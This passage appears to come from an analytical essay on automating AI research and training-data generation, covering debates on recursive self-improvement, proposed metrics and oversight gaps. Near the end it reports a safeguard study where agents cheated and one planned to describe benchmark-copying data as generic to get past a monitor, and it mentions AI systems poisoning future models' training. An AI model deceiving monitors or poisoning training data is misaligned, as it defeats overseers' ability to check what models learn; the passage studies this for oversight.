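Greenblatt thinks the loop is real but that its effect will be gradual. He sees no reason to expect a sudden jump when models can build good training environments mostly by themselves, because well before then they would be helping people build mediocre ones.

He also argues that the existing trend in AI progress already includes this kind of improvement. Better environments probably drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, as other advances drove earlier progress. Together, these advances produce a fairly steady trend, though each feels enormous to the people working on it. If companies suddenly put more effort into environments, they would take it from other projects that were nearly as valuable.

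Greenblatt accepts that a breakthrough could break the trend, and he counts perhaps two in about 20 years that clearly did: large-scale deep learning and large-scale pretraining of language models. He also accepts that models generating their own environments could accelerate progress. In September 2025 he saw little sign that this was happening, though he said it was hard to tell.

Greenblatt says that steady progress has been possible because the effort going into AI has grown exponentially. If so, each round of improvement would presumably have been smaller than the last without the extra money and people, which suggests that k has been below 1 for AI research as a whole. That may change once models supply much of the effort themselves.

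Another commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought Greenblatt had given the loop too little weight. Greenblatt expected substantial gains from automating the construction of environments, and the commenter saw that automation as a plausible route to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems repeatedly improve their successors. The commenter also doubted that models were many years from building difficult environments, such as most of the software that lets a model play a Pokémon game. The objection is reasonable, because a gradual start is compatible with later acceleration, but the commenter gave no reason to think that k is above 1.

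The thousand environments described at the CSET workshop fit both views. Greenblatt could argue that such work was already part of the 2025 trend, while the commenter could point to how much one employee had produced. The workshop report doesn't mention the quality of the environments.

Toner and colleagues found this pattern throughout the workshop and set out four ways in which automation might proceed:

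- Models take over more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- Models take over more and more of the research, but the improvements become too small to sustain the loop.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that progress depends on and models can't yet do.

The first two correspond to k above and below 1, and the third is the bottleneck argument. The fourth would apply to data work if people stopped writing examples and designed graders instead.

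New evidence may not settle which of these views is right, because each side can explain results that seem to contradict it. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle with a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, whereas people who expect fast progress blame clumsy software that developers will soon fix. The same could happen with data generation. If models made excellent data for mathematics, the fast-progress side would expect other subjects to follow, and the slow-progress side would say that mathematics was easy because a program can check the answers.

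More specific predictions would help. Anyone who thinks checkers are the real limit should expect models to keep failing on poor data in languages like Kalamang even as their mathematics data improve, while those who expect general progress should be willing to give a date by which the failures will stop.

The participants also disagreed about how much automated AI research would affect the rest of the economy. AI companies have plenty of data about their own research but much less about how other industries work. They might automate AI research completely and still have to collect data slowly from hospitals or factories. AI systems that can generate training data for new domains could shorten or remove that delay. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how little data models need to learn a new task, how well training in simulations transfers to the real world, and whether automated data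 collection succeeds.

### Which measurements would register automated data work?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research automation, most of which AI companies would have to collect themselves. None specifically measures data generation, but several should change if models take over data work.

| Metric | Possible effect of automated data work | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
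| How researchers spend their time | Less time making data, more time reviewing it | New company priorities |
| How the company uses its computing power | More spent on running models internally | Wider use of coding agents |
| Capital share of research spending | Computing replaces paid human work | Larger training runs |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people needed for data work | Changes in funding |
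| Faults found in AI-generated work | More faulty data if review doesn't keep up | Changes in how well reviewers find faults |
| Actions that AI systems may take without approval | Agents can add data to a training run | Rules that don't match actual practice |

Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing. Suppose a company spends $800 million on computing, $150 million on staff and $50 million on data from human contractors, which gives a capital share of 80 per cent. If models replace all the contractors' work using $10 million of extra computing, the share rises to 84.4 per cent. It would rise to the same figure if the company kept the contractors and spent another $280 million on computing for larger training runs, so capital share alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

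The metrics would also need more detail. Chan and colleagues suggest categories for researchers' time, such as coding, meetings and reading papers, but none for making or correcting data. Their examples of AI-generated work to check for faults don't include datasets. A count of AI researchers would miss most of the outside contractors who write examples and compare answers. Toner and colleagues come closer to the detail needed by suggesting that companies report spending on synthetic data and data collection separately from other computing and staff costs.

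Even good metrics could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might automate nearly all its research and still progress slowly because one task depended on people. Automating that task could then speed up everything while barely changing the metrics. If data work were the last 5 per cent of the original effort, automating it would raise the automated share from 95 to 100 per cent but remove the bottleneck that had limited research to 20 times its original speed.

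### Oversight of what models learn

People who write training examples have some idea of what a model is learning, but this is harder to know when models write most of the data. Chan and colleagues describe this problem as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

The amount of material alone can widen this gap. If a reviewer needed half an hour per environment, checking a thousand generated environments would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Checking a random 50 would take 25 hours, but even if all 50 were sound, as many as 6 per cent of the full set, or about 60 environments, could plausibly be faulty.

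Automation can also make oversight easier. Agents leave detailed records of what they do, and researchers who no longer write routine data have more time to review the agents' work. Companies might use that time to develop stronger models instead, which would increase the need for oversight.

Chen and colleagues tested safeguards. Before training, each agent had to describe its method and data in writing. One monitor model checked the code for forbidden data, and another compared the code with the description. After the runs, further checks found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Ten of these involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and one agent planned to describe such data as generic so the monitor would accept it. None of the ten reached the top three for its failure. But the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the true number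 may be higher.

A generator can also do harm without cheating. Correct answers can carry hidden traits from the model that wrote them, so a careful reader of the data could still miss a problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a blog post that summarises Chan and colleagues' paper, warns that AI systems could poison the training of future systems without anyone knowing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

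Developers therefore need to test the trained models as well as the data, using tests that the agents that generated the data have not seen. It would also help to train a second model on data from an unrelated generator. If only one of the two models developed an unwanted trait, developers would have reason to suspect the data.
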